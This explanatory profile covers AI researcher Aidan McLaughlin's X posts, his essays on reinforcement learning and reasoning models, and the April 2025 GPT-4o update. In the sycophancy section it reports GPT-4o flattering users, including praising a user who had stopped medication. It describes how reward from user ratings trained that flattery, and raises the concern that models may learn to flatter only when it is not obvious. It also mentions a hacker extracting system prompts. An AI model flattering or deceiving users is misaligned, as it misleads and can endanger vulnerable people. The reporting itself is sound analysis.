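# Aidan McLaughlin's X account: posts on AI progress, model behavior and working at OpenAI

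## Who Aidan McLaughlin is and what he posts

Aidan McLaughlin is an AI researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He posts on X as @aidan_mclau and had about 45,000 followers in late 2025. He often writes there about how AI systems improve, how chatbots should behave, and what it is like to work in an AI lab. He has also written two longer essays on how AI systems improve. He helped create AidanBench, a test of language models' creativity.

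### Career

McLaughlin's earliest listed work was in computer chess. From 2018 to 2020 he worked anonymously with the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program whose neural network learned chess by playing against itself. In November 2024 he wrote on his personal page that he had worked on benchmarking and "model topology", not as a developer. Benchmarking a chess program means playing successive versions against fixed opponents under fixed conditions to find out which changes make it stronger. Leela won the Top Chess Engine Championship, a leading contest for chess programs, in 2019 and 2020. The June 2026 version of his page still mentions both titles but omits the remark about not being a developer.

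By late 2024 he was leading a startup, the Topology Research Corporation, backed by Starship Ventures. Its product was a "Continuous Learning Model", which McLaughlin described as the first in the world to acquire knowledge, skills and preferences with use. A standard language model can draw on what a person types during a conversation, but its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed after training, so it carries nothing into the next conversation unless other software has saved notes. McLaughlin said at the time that he was researching scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies it with memory, tools and instructions. The product may therefore have added memory to an existing model rather than used a new training method.

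Topology has since changed its business. In June 2026 McLaughlin wrote that he "led" the company, in the past tense, and that it runs an investment fund themed around artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The fund is "long-only", meaning it buys assets it expects to rise and does not bet on others falling. He did not make clear whether he has kept a stake in it.

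On 13 January 2025 he announced on X that he had joined OpenAI "to work on model design". SuperX, an analytics service for X users, has the text in its copy of his account data. He said his subject was "agi character and capabilities" and compared the job to shooting an arrow into space, where a one-degree difference in aim puts the destinations millions of light-years apart. The premise, which matters for his later posts about chatbots, is that small early choices about how a model behaves can grow into large differences.

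The move was abrupt, at least in public. Less than six weeks earlier, while still running a startup, he had posted that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had the best model by a wide margin. He also wrote at the time that OpenAI had no leading model and was putting its effort into products meant to kill startups.

"Model design" seems at first to have meant work close to the product. In April 2025 McLaughlin gave an interview to the technology talk show TBPN. According to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin on model naming chaos, post-training design* (2025), OpenAI's model names were so unclear that even designers inside the company, including McLaughlin, struggled with them. The interview also covered the sudden popularity of image generation in GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users saw a single leap from the older image generator DALL-E to GPT-4o, although the underlying updates had been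 gradual. He also argued that a stigma against "wrappers", products built on top of another company's model, had wrongly discouraged developers from making useful things. This is a second-hand summary, but all of its points concern how models reach users, and little of it covers how researchers train them.

By November 2025 McLaughlin's X profile read "research scientist", and in a reply held by SuperX he told a user that he now did "a bit more rl science and a bit less chatting sadly". That week he announced GPT-5.1 Instant, a ChatGPT model, and said he had helped train it. In June 2026 he described his job as research on reinforcement learning, a training method explained below, and said he had helped train GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5.

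That is the latest dated account of his role, which could have changed in the second half of 2026. McLaughlin also updates the page unevenly. The June 2026 version still has the same line as the November 2024 version about the AidanBench paper appearing online "soon". The list of models must be fairly recent, since he could not have written it in 2024, but the page as a whole is weak evidence of what he does now.

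### The account

SuperX recorded 45,040 followers and 16,457 posts as of 16 November 2025, the last date with data in a January 2026 copy of its page. X's post count includes replies and reposts.

McLaughlin writes almost entirely in lower case, often in one or two lines. Many posts are jokes about life at an AI lab. In October 2025 he reported that a colleague had changed every constant near 40 in his training run to 42 and every constant near 3 to pi, and that the run was going well. Other posts ask readers for help. In late January 2025, about two weeks after he joined OpenAI, he asked for one-sentence examples of GPT-4o's "slop", the stale, formulaic writing that annoys chatbot users, and promised to answer every comment. A month later he offered to reply to any comment with a response from GPT-4.5, then a new model. When GPT-5.1 Instant came out, he answered users one by one about its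 speed, its safety and how talkative it was.

His readers include people who work in AI. Smol AI, an AI newsletter, has a tag for him, and its issue on the rollout of GPT-5 lists his handle alongside those of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president. SuperX's list of accounts that interacted with his in the two weeks to mid-November 2025 includes those of Nathan Lambert, who researches open models at the Allen Institute for AI; Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind; and hobbyists with a few hundred followers.

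The posts that drew the largest response are often not about AI. The two most-liked in SuperX's data are about a political protest and capitalism. In the selection below, the engagement counts have little to do with one another or with how relevant a post is to AI.

| Post | Date | Views | Likes | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "No Kings" protest | June 2025 | 2,627,484 | 69,826 | 4,390 |
| "god i love capitalism", with a video | May 2025 | 3,264,397 | 21,060 | 395 |
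| His father's advice on a crashing training run | September 2025 | 230,627 | 7,924 | 94 |
| Joining OpenAI | January 2025 | 410,475 | 3,836 | 492 |
| Growth in the length of task AI can finish | August 2025 | 6,498,399 | 2,859 | 372 |
| Request for examples of "slop" | January 2025 | 227,925 | 983 | 366 |
| How much a model learns from reinforcement learning | October 2025 | 526 | 8 | 1 |

The post on task length was the most viewed in the data, but it drew only about one like for every 2,270 views. The joke about his father, who suggested turning the run off and on again, which worked, drew one for every 29. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, so views measure reach, not agreement. Reply counts are also hard to interpret. In October 2025 he posted a view about consciousness that he expected readers to hate, and it drew 411 replies and 762 likes. One of his clearest technical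 arguments from that autumn is at the bottom of the table, with 526 views.

### What survives of the account

SuperX has two sets of his posts. The first lists his most-liked and most-replied-to posts, 24 different posts in all, the oldest from May 2024. The second covers 17 October to 16 November 2025 day by day, with just under ninety posts and replies. Together they make up less than one percent of what he had posted by then. SuperX also supplies a flattering sketch of his personality and "life purpose", which has no value as evidence.

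The lists give exact wording, dates and counts, but only for posts that found an audience. They would not show a prediction McLaughlin made in early 2025 that nobody noticed, or one he quietly took back. The daily run is much closer to his ordinary output, and more than half of it is replies, but it covers a single month. Outside that month, most of his replies are missing, and so is anything he deleted. The missing replies particularly affect coverage of his essays. He complained in February 2025 that X made him put Substack links in the comments under a post, and these data rarely include those comments.

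Context is often missing as well. Several of the popular posts are a few words above a picture, and the words alone ("okay this is wild") mean little. Replies appear without the messages they answer. On 12 November 2025, for example, McLaughlin apologized to Lambert for a post from the day before that he now thought unnecessary. He probably meant his remark the previous evening, San Francisco time, that Anthropic did not know how to do reinforcement learning well. But Lambert's side of the exchange is missing, and only the timing suggests that the apology refers to that remark.

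In October 2025, McLaughlin told another user that he disagreed with OpenAI about many things and did not post about them. He wrote that readers online "only see the things i think are worth defending". He has made exceptions, such as a later post about the Pentagon, but even a complete archive of his posts would give only a partial picture of his opinions about his employer.

### Terms used in his posts

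A language model learns in two stages. In pre-training, it adjusts its weights to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The result can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and manner, such as whether it follows instructions, how it reasons, and how warm or blunt it sounds. McLaughlin says he is particularly interested in scaling post-training and human feedback "to pre-training compute scale", which means using as much computing power for the second stage as for the first.

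A developer can also change a chatbot's behavior without any training by editing its system message, or system prompt, a set of hidden instructions placed before a conversation. Because the message is only text, the developer can rewrite it quickly and every user gets the new version. Unintended effects can spread just as fast. In April 2025, for example, McLaughlin blamed a system message for flattery in GPT-4o.

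Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the main methods of post-training. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a program, or a second model trained to imitate people's ratings.

A common objection to RL is that it is an inefficient way to learn. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and the grader returns only pass or fail, the model gets at most one bit of information, the amount in a single yes-or-no answer. Pre-training on the same amount of text gives it 10,000 separate predictions to learn from. In a little-read post from October 2025, which SuperX preserves, McLaughlin accepted the arithmetic but disputed the conclusion, writing that the one bit "may be 10k times more valuable" than predicting low-quality text from the internet. By his own figures, that would only make RL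 equal to pre-training per token, and he offered no measurement to support it.

RL works best on tasks that are easy to verify, meaning that a computer can check the answers automatically, reliably and at little cost. A program can compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests, millions of times. No such check exists for a eulogy or career advice. The grader then has to be a person, who is slow and expensive, or a model that imitates people's judgments and can learn to favor flattery as they do.

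A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through RL to write out a long chain of thought, its intermediate steps, before it answers. McLaughlin calls such models "reasoners". In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the company became confident in the approach in mid-2023, when a research project named RLSlow produced the first results suggesting that the company could scale up this kind of training. He says the training unlocked pretrained models' ability "to form their own chains of thought". Competition math and programming suit this training because answers are easy to check. In February 2025 McLaughlin joked about a claim that someone had trained reasoners on real-world uses instead.

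Long chains of thought cost money each time someone asks a question because they use more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. Compute rises roughly in line with the number of tokens written, so a 200-token answer that follows 5,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 26 times as much computing as the same answer given straight away, and it takes longer. SuperX shows McLaughlin describing a compromise for GPT-5.1 Instant, in which the model sometimes wrote a short chain of thought that OpenAI kept hidden and had made so quick that users would not notice the delay.

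## His arguments about how AI improves

In a 2024 essay, McLaughlin argued that a language model can get better by thinking for longer, without being made larger. By the time he wrote a second essay on the question that November, OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, and he concluded that they had improved mainly at math, code and exams. He wrote more favorably about reinforcement learning in his 2025 posts, after he had joined OpenAI.

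### What chess suggested about thinking time

The first essay, "AI Search: The Bitter-er Lesson", draws on his years with Leela. Its title plays on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the RL researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Leela, which had taught itself to play, seemed to prove him right. In 2018, McLaughlin and others on the team noticed that larger networks beat smaller ones when both examined the same number of positions. In 2020 the team gathered donated computing power, some of it from friends' graphics cards, and trained its largest network yet. Leela then lost the championship to Stockfish, a rival that used chess knowledge hand-coded by programmers.

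McLaughlin's explanation is that Stockfish had better search. A chess engine has an evaluation function, which estimates who is winning in a given position. Search tries out moves, replies and further replies, applies the evaluation at the end of each line, and works backward to the move that holds up best. More search can make up for a cruder evaluation, because a mistake that is hard to see now is often obvious six moves later. The user can get more search by letting the engine run longer.

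He thought the same could hold for language models. If they could search, a lab could pay for more inference compute and get abilities that would otherwise require a larger model. He raised the possibility of automating AI research immediately instead of waiting for a giant computing cluster in 2030.

The chess history is more complicated than the lesson suggests, because Stockfish adopted a small neural network later in 2020 and its lead since then is partly due to learning. Search does still seem to matter, since Stockfish 14 solved Plaskett's Puzzle, a famously hard composed position, much more efficiently than Leela. The bigger difficulty is that a chess engine has the exact rules and can detect checkmate, but a model searching through possible business strategies has no such test of which line of thought is going well.

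### "The Problem with Reasoners"

The second essay, *The Problem with Reasoners* (2024), is about that difficulty. McLaughlin opened by saying that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had proved his earlier prediction right. He then said that such models "suck on problems you should care about".

McLaughlin began by arguing that RL works well where reward is clear and frequent, as in board games, high-frequency trading and protein folding. He wrote that as a high-school student he had wondered how to train an agent to write philosophy essays. A teacher's grades could serve as the reward, but then the agent would never surpass the teacher. Real philosophical breakthroughs could not replace the grades because they are too rare to provide a steady signal.

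He then guessed that OpenAI had built o1 by taking a language model such as GPT-4, collecting a large set of questions with known answers, and running RL with each reasoning step as an action and the correctness of the final answer as the reward. His examples of checkable material were code, school exams with answer keys, and proofs in the language Lean. Earlier RL agents could not have learned from such material because they would have had to learn language first.

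OpenAI hoped that reasoning learned on problems with easily verified answers would carry over to everything else. McLaughlin called this a "trillion-dollar question", and most of his argument depends on his answer, that o1-style models "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training". He compared this hope with an earlier one, that training on images would improve a model's spatial reasoning. But GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on text, images and audio together, scored about the same as its predecessors on spatial reasoning tests.

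The remaining steps in his argument concern how long a model can think. Stockfish can work on a position for ten seconds or ten months, but the longest reasoning he had seen from o1 was about 10,000 tokens, and typical use was nearer 1,000. He wrote that OpenAI's reasoning team agreed this was a problem and expected more RL to fix it. He objected that more RL on a model of fixed size seemed to damage its other skills. He also argued that if longer thinking requires more training, users still have to wait for the next model, which inference compute should have made unnecessary.

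So he concluded that labs also needed larger models. Without them, he argued, AI would stay at GPT-4's level in corporate strategy, philosophy, understanding social trends and giving feedback on essays. He even doubted that reasoners would be very useful in math and programming, where he thought the best people also need taste.

### How good his evidence was

His best evidence was OpenAI's own comparison of GPT-4o with o1-preview, the early release of o1. The reasoning model did worse on personal writing and no better on editing text, at six times the price. He would expect this result if skills did not transfer. It fits less well with his remedy of larger models, because he also believed that o1-preview was the largest model OpenAI had released since the original GPT-4. OpenAI does not publish model sizes, so he inferred this from the model's price and behavior. If he was right, its greater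 size was not enough to make it write better than GPT-4o.

He also cited EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, on which the smaller o1-mini scored about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. But o1-mini may have scored badly because it was small. Isolating the effect of RL would require testing the same model before and after RL, and outsiders had no access to the earlier version.

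For his third test, McLaughlin asked two models for a haiku about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. One was R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the other was Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary Anthropic model told to reason in sentence-long steps. He could not tell from the reasoning which was which, and took this as a sign that R1's training had added nothing outside math and code. R1's lines have six, eight and five syllables, so the last is correct, though McLaughlin wrote that all three were wrong. Claude's poem has the required five, seven and five. That supports his case more than the similar reasoning does, but the test compared only one poem from each model.

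McLaughlin's claim that RL damages other skills rests on a remark by Nathan Lambert about his own training runs, in which "normal evaluations have totally tanked" by a certain point. Lambert's experience is useful evidence, but it does not show that the damage is unavoidable, since a developer can mix other tasks into the training. McLaughlin's own experience with o1-preview also counted against the claim. He named it his joint favorite model and found it great on tasks unlike its training, which he attributed to the model's size.

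### Whether RL needs an answer key

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, accepted much of this but disputed the premise that RL needs perfect or easy verification. The commenter argued that it needs only a judge that is slightly better at picking good answers than the model is at producing them. The model would make several quick guesses, the judge would pick the most promising, and training would make similar guesses more likely. The commenter left open whether this would be efficient enough to beat building larger models.

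The statistics support the reply up to a point. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers only 55 percent of the time. Over 1,000 pairs, it will be right about 550 times and wrong about 450, a margin of 100. Chance alone would typically produce a margin of about 30 in either direction. Even a poor judge gives a usable signal, as long as its mistakes are random. If it consistently prefers long or flattering answers, more training makes the model longer-winded or more flattering. AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program that both sides cite, could correct its judgments using the results of finished games.

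McLaughlin had already helped build an automatic grader for open-ended work. McLaughlin, Uppuluri and colleagues, in *AidanBench*, a paper for a workshop at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested how many different ideas a model could produce in answer to one question. According to SourcePulse's *AidanBench by aidanmclaughlin*, a summary of the project's code, the test works as follows:

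- The model answers an open-ended question, such as one asking for an explanation of Japan's Lost Decades, its long economic slump after 1990. The test then asks again and again for an answer it has not yet given.
- Each answer gets a coherence score out of 100 and a novelty score. For novelty, the code on uithub, a site that copies software repositories, uses an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
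- The run ends when coherence falls to 15 or below, or novelty to 0.15 or below. The score for the question is the number of valid answers up to then.

A model that gave twelve distinct explanations of Japan's slump and then reworded the first would score 12. The test sets a low bar for coherence, so it rewards many passable ideas over a few excellent ones. A lab that used the score as a reward in RL would probably get a model that writes long lists of barely sensible suggestions, a problem similar to the one with imperfect judges.

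McLaughlin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between AidanBench scores and existing benchmarks. This fits his view that exam results are a poor guide to open-ended work, but the correlation could also be weak for other reasons, such as noise in the scores or differences in how readily models keep going.

### What later models showed

*Breaking Barriers* (2025), by Chuxuan Hu and colleagues, is the closest later test of his claim about transfer. They compared published RL-trained models with the models they were trained from, which gave them the before-and-after comparison that he lacked. They also trained models on a single domain and tested them on others. Gains were large on tasks similar to the training material but inconsistent on other tasks, and they could vanish when a task required a different kind of reasoning. McLaughlin was therefore right to doubt that transfer is automatic,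 though "do not meaningfully generalize" was too sweeping.

His doubts about programming have held up less well. Developers greatly increased RL training in 2025, and according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), progress on software engineering tasks that year was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate.

He was wrong about GPT-4.5. In the essay he wrote that he had expected it by December 2023 and no longer knew whether it would ever appear. OpenAI released it in February 2025, three months after the essay. Later events gave more support to one of his reasons for the delay, that large models are too expensive to run when smaller ones score about as well. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July and directed developers to the cheaper GPT-4.1. By that summer, Redwood Research had counted several training runs that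 used much more computing power than GPT-4's, but it saw no very large jumps in ability as a result. The extra computing power does not necessarily mean that the models were larger.

McLaughlin's tone changed too. In October 2025 he posted, "if i asked the people what they wanted, they would've said bigger models", which SuperX lists with 223 replies. The joke adapts a line often attributed to Henry Ford, that customers would have asked for faster horses, implying that bigger models are an unimaginative request. Two weeks later he promoted GPT-5.1 Instant as better than GPT-4o in both "EQ and IQ", and as the first chat model to use a chain of thought. He was advertising a product he had helped train, but his claim that a model that reasons was also better with people reversed the one in his essay.

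### What one bit of reward is worth

That same October, he defended RL by arguing that its one bit of reward might be worth 10,000 times more than predicting "slop" from the internet. This answered an argument then in circulation that RL is inefficient, which Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, set out in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition math problem in its first version and about 23,000 in a later one. If the model gets only a pass-or-fail grade for that work, it learns less than 0.0001 bits per token.

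The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel added that the grade often carries less than one bit. If a model passes a fraction *p* of the time, a result carries −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits on average. That is one bit when *p* is one half, but only 0.08 when the model passes one attempt in a hundred, because failure is then expected. Pre-training has a much higher ceiling, which *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Beren, 2026) puts at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or nearly 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000. Real text is much more predictable than this ceiling assumes, but McLaughlin's factor of 10,000 would make up the difference only if each token of ordinary text taught the model about one bit.

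His argument was stronger when he separated the amount of information from its value. A model can absorb a huge number of bits about spelling and celebrity gossip without getting better at anything a user wants, whereas a grade directly reflects whether it solved the problem. RL's record also suggests that simply counting bits leaves something out. Beren had at first agreed with Ord's reasoning and found RL's continued success "pretty mysterious".

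McLaughlin was quoting a post by Rohan Pandey, who had also worked at OpenAI. In *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously*, Pandey recalls that in February 2025 the company's reasoning team was mastering all its training tasks every few weeks. He writes that reinforcement learning can improve a model on any problem where "verification is easier than generation". That covers far more than problems with answer keys, since many people who cannot write a good novel can recognize one.

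None of this settles whether the gains transfer, so the post does not contradict the essay. A bit of reward could be extremely valuable for math but little use for writing a eulogy. He now lists an interest in scaling up human feedback, which is aimed at tasks like the eulogy, since people can judge work that no program can check.

Later work also supports the essay's other complaint, that longer thinking requires more RL. Ord has argued that RL helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that it takes about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter from the AI research group Epoch AI, replies that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. If so, users do have to wait for new training, as McLaughlin complained,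 but the ability also becomes cheaper as they wait.

### Tasks of a thousand millennia

His much-viewed post of 19 August 2025 is about a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. McLaughlin extended the trend to when he would be as old as his mother was when he graduated. By then, he wrote, AI could do tasks that would take a person "~1000 millennia".

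A thousand millennia is a million years, or two billion hours at 2,000 working hours a year. Starting from one hour, roughly where the best models stood in March 2025, it takes about 31 doublings to get there (2³¹ is about 2.1 billion). The date depends heavily on the pace, which AI Digest, an explainer site, puts at four months per doubling for 2024 and 2025:

| Doubling time | Time for 31 doublings | Date, counting from March 2025 |
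|---|---|---|
| 7 months (McLaughlin's figure) | 18 years | 2043 |
| 135 days (2025 pace, Redwood Research) | 11.5 years | 2036 |
| 4 months (2024–2025 pace, AI Digest) | 10.3 years | 2035 |
| 7 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 5.6 years | 2030 |

He called a seven-month doubling time conservative, and the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 supports that view. AI Digest calculated that even on the slower trend, models would reach eight-hour tasks in 2027 and 40-hour tasks in 2028.

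The record so far is good evidence about the next year or two. The original trend covered about six years, or ten doublings, and McLaughlin's post extends it by another 18 years, or about 30 doublings. He assumes that computing power, money and research ideas will keep growing fast enough throughout that period. He also assumes that a trend measured largely on software tasks applies to tasks of all kinds. Software is the classic example of a domain where results are easy to verify, so he is assuming that gains in such domains transfer to others, which he had denied nine months earlier.

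The word "reliably" in his post is too strong for a measure based on success half the time. The tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time have been about a quarter as long, but at his pace that stricter standard would add only two doublings, or 14 months. A harder problem is defining a million-year task, since nobody could time a person doing one. We can imagine a million people working for a year, but much of their work would be short tasks done in parallel, not one line of work in which each step depends on everything before it.

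No known forecast by McLaughlin gives a year for AGI. In the November 2024 essay he expected "transformative AI to come remarkably soon", and in October 2025 he posted about the "Shocking Smoothness and Continuity of AI Progress". The time-horizon trend does not give a date either, because METR's researchers describe AGI as having an infinite time horizon, and a quantity that doubles every seven months never becomes infinite. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the first took seven months and each later one were 10 percent shorter, infinitely many would fit into 70 months. Critics object that the thirty-first doubling would then take about nine days, and nothing that goes into building AI changes that fast.

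## His posts on chatbot flattery, personality and consciousness

On 30 January 2025, McLaughlin used his account to collect feedback on GPT-4o, asking for examples of its "slop". He wanted to hear about whatever made readers want to "frisbee" their laptops "into a river", and he asked them to repost the request.

Developers learn more from one-sentence replies than from ChatGPT's feedback buttons, because a sentence can explain why a user disliked an answer. But the replies came from a narrow group, people who follow AI researchers on X and dislike formulaic writing enough to complain about it. He also asked only what annoyed them, and flattery often pleases people, so they could easily have left it out.

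### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted many examples of its overblown praise on social media. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) wrote that ChatGPT had called her material "absolutely pivotal" and praised her "great instincts". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. In a more serious case, reported in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user said they had stopped taking medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

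Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system message. McLaughlin announced the change the next morning in a post that got 603,000 views. He wrote that OpenAI had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" but had "found an antidote". He added that GPT-4o should already be slightly better and would keep improving that week.

OpenAI did not publish its system messages, but Pliny the Liberator, a well-known hacker, had tricked the model into outputting both versions. Simon Willison compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. In the old message, OpenAI told GPT-4o to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". In the new one, it told the model to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

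OpenAI confirmed that the line about the user's vibe did not cause the problem, and Willison later added a correction. Other observers reported that the line had been in the message for much longer. The comparison had seemed to confirm McLaughlin's explanation because a chatbot that copies an excited user's mood could easily end up gushing. The new wording was a stopgap while OpenAI restored the earlier version of the model. The rollback began on Monday 28 April, the day of McLaughlin's post, and took about 24 hours.

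### What went wrong in training

That week, OpenAI wrote in a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several weighted reward signals, including whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

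OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, training favors the honest answer. Once user ratings have more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer gets the higher total, and training makes answers like it more common, even if nobody decided to reward flattery.

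The cause may have been more complicated. The update also brought in fresher data and changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment.

OpenAI also explained that it had released the update because its standard tests looked good and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". None of the release checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI told its models not to be sycophantic in the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave.

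The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured whether users approved of the model, and the new reward had already trained the model partly to win their approval. The testers' unease was more independent evidence. OpenAI described these testers as experienced model designers, which was McLaughlin's line of work, but did not name them.

McLaughlin's post was therefore right about the quick fix and wrong, or at best incomplete, about the cause. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI mentioned the system message only as a way of limiting the damage. The old wording may still have made things worse, since an instruction to match the user's mood could have a stronger effect on a model that has just been trained to please. In his defense, he called the change a "first fix", promised only a slight improvement, and was writing on the first working day after the update. SuperX has no later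 correction from him, though it has few of his replies from that month. Three months later, Georgetown Law still quoted his explanation, without Willison's correction, as a sign that OpenAI had released the update too early.

### Criticism and promised changes

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed OpenAI's openness but thought the company had missed the main lesson, since it had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. He argued that training on users' approval will keep pushing models toward flattery. He also wanted the expert testers to be able to veto a release, or at least wanted OpenAI to have to persuade them first.

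OpenAI defends using the ratings by arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is reasonable when a response contains a wrong fact or broken code. But some users will also press thumbs-down when told that their business plan is bad, so even negative ratings can teach a model to agree with users.

OpenAI promised changes to its testing that partly matched what Mowshowitz wanted. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, consider trials with volunteers and announce smaller updates. That July, Georgetown Law pointed out that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept these promises, because the company had published only summaries of its fixes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman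 that a developer who trains a model not to flatter may only teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious".

McLaughlin seems to have kept his faith in measuring users' reactions, judging by two jokes he made in autumn 2025. In October he called the Statsig team, which works on A/B testing, his favorite alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend). In November he described an imaginary company, "slopslots", that used reinforcement learning to make casino games extract as much money as possible. The algorithm became so good at this that it started teaching users entrepreneurship so they would have more to gamble in the long run.

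The slopslots joke resembles OpenAI's real proposal, in its first explanation, to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage some flattery, since bad advice eventually hurts people. But a chatbot could also score well on long-term satisfaction by making people depend on it, like the slopslots customers who are still gambling at the end of the joke.

### Warmth and safety in GPT-5 and GPT-5.1

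OpenAI got the opposite complaint about GPT-5, released in August 2025. McLaughlin later wrote that the company had done so much safety testing and RL on the chat version "that people found it quite cold". He also wrote about the broader problem of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to or dependence on a chatbot, though none of his posts in the SuperX data deals directly with users' attachment to GPT-4o. On 27 October he admitted that OpenAI had claimed large safety improvements in emotional reliance and mental health without publishing "hard evidence" for them. He then posted two images of what he said was the evidence.

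Results that OpenAI published two weeks later support the direction of his claim. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a safety report on its next models, GPT-5.1 Instant scored better than the August version of GPT-5's chat model and worse than the October version on both mental health and emotional reliance, so the October version must have improved on the August one. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so they do not show how much safer ordinary use had become.

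The report came out on 12 November, the day McLaughlin announced GPT-5.1 Instant as "likely the safest chatbot in the world". OpenAI tested the model on prepared conversations and measured how often it gave bad responses to real users during A/B tests.

| GPT-5.1 Instant | Compared with GPT-5's August chat model | Compared with GPT-5's October chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, prepared conversations | Better | Slightly worse |
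| Mental health, real users | Not reported | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, prepared conversations | Better | Slightly worse |
| Emotional reliance, real users | Better | Worse, low confidence |
| Self-harm and suicide, real users | Not reported | No clear change, low confidence |
| Sexual and violent content, prepared conversations | Better | Slightly worse |

These results do not support his claim. OpenAI compared the model only with its own earlier ones, so the report has no evidence about rival chatbots. OpenAI's October model also did slightly better on several tests, though GPT-5.1 Instant resisted jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) better than its predecessor. Eight minutes after his announcement, McLaughlin told a user that the model's success was "being as safe as the previous one, but without it getting in your way", which was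 closer to the evidence.

The measurements with real users are weak because bad responses are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, an A/B test of 100,000 conversations would produce about ten bad responses on average. Chance alone would often add or remove three, so OpenAI could easily miss a 30 percent increase. The prepared conversations avoid this problem, but OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models had handled badly, which biases the comparison in favor of a newer model.

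His other claim, that GPT-5.1 Instant was better than GPT-4o in both "EQ and IQ", is harder to check. OpenAI called the model "warmer, more intelligent" in *GPT‑5.1* (2025), but it was announcing an upgrade to GPT-5. McLaughlin also named GPT-5's chat model as the main comparison when he sent test results to one user. Warmth is also a doubtful sign of emotional intelligence, as GPT-4o had shown in April. Mowshowitz titled his review *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, using a slang term for flattery. He worried that OpenAI was presenting its safety problems as specific to GPT-4o when they were fundamental to its business. The slightly worse results on emotional reliance fit that worry, since OpenAI had made the model warmer after users asked for one they would enjoy talking to. But the differences were small, and warmth may not have caused them.

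Fidji Simo wrote in OpenAI's *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that cases of harmful attachment are "extremely rare, but they matter deeply". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even a problem that affected one user in 10,000 would have affected 50,000 people.

Some users later became attached to GPT-5.1 as well. In *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked for its return and complained that GPT-5.3 Instant sounded friendly but kept contradicting points the user had already qualified. McLaughlin lists both generations among the models he helped train. A developer cannot easily tell from such a complaint whether the new model is needlessly argumentative or the user misses being told they are right. OpenAI has since made its tests more realistic. The mental-health tests in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) include simulated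 users who try to draw out bad responses.

### "Obviously conscious"

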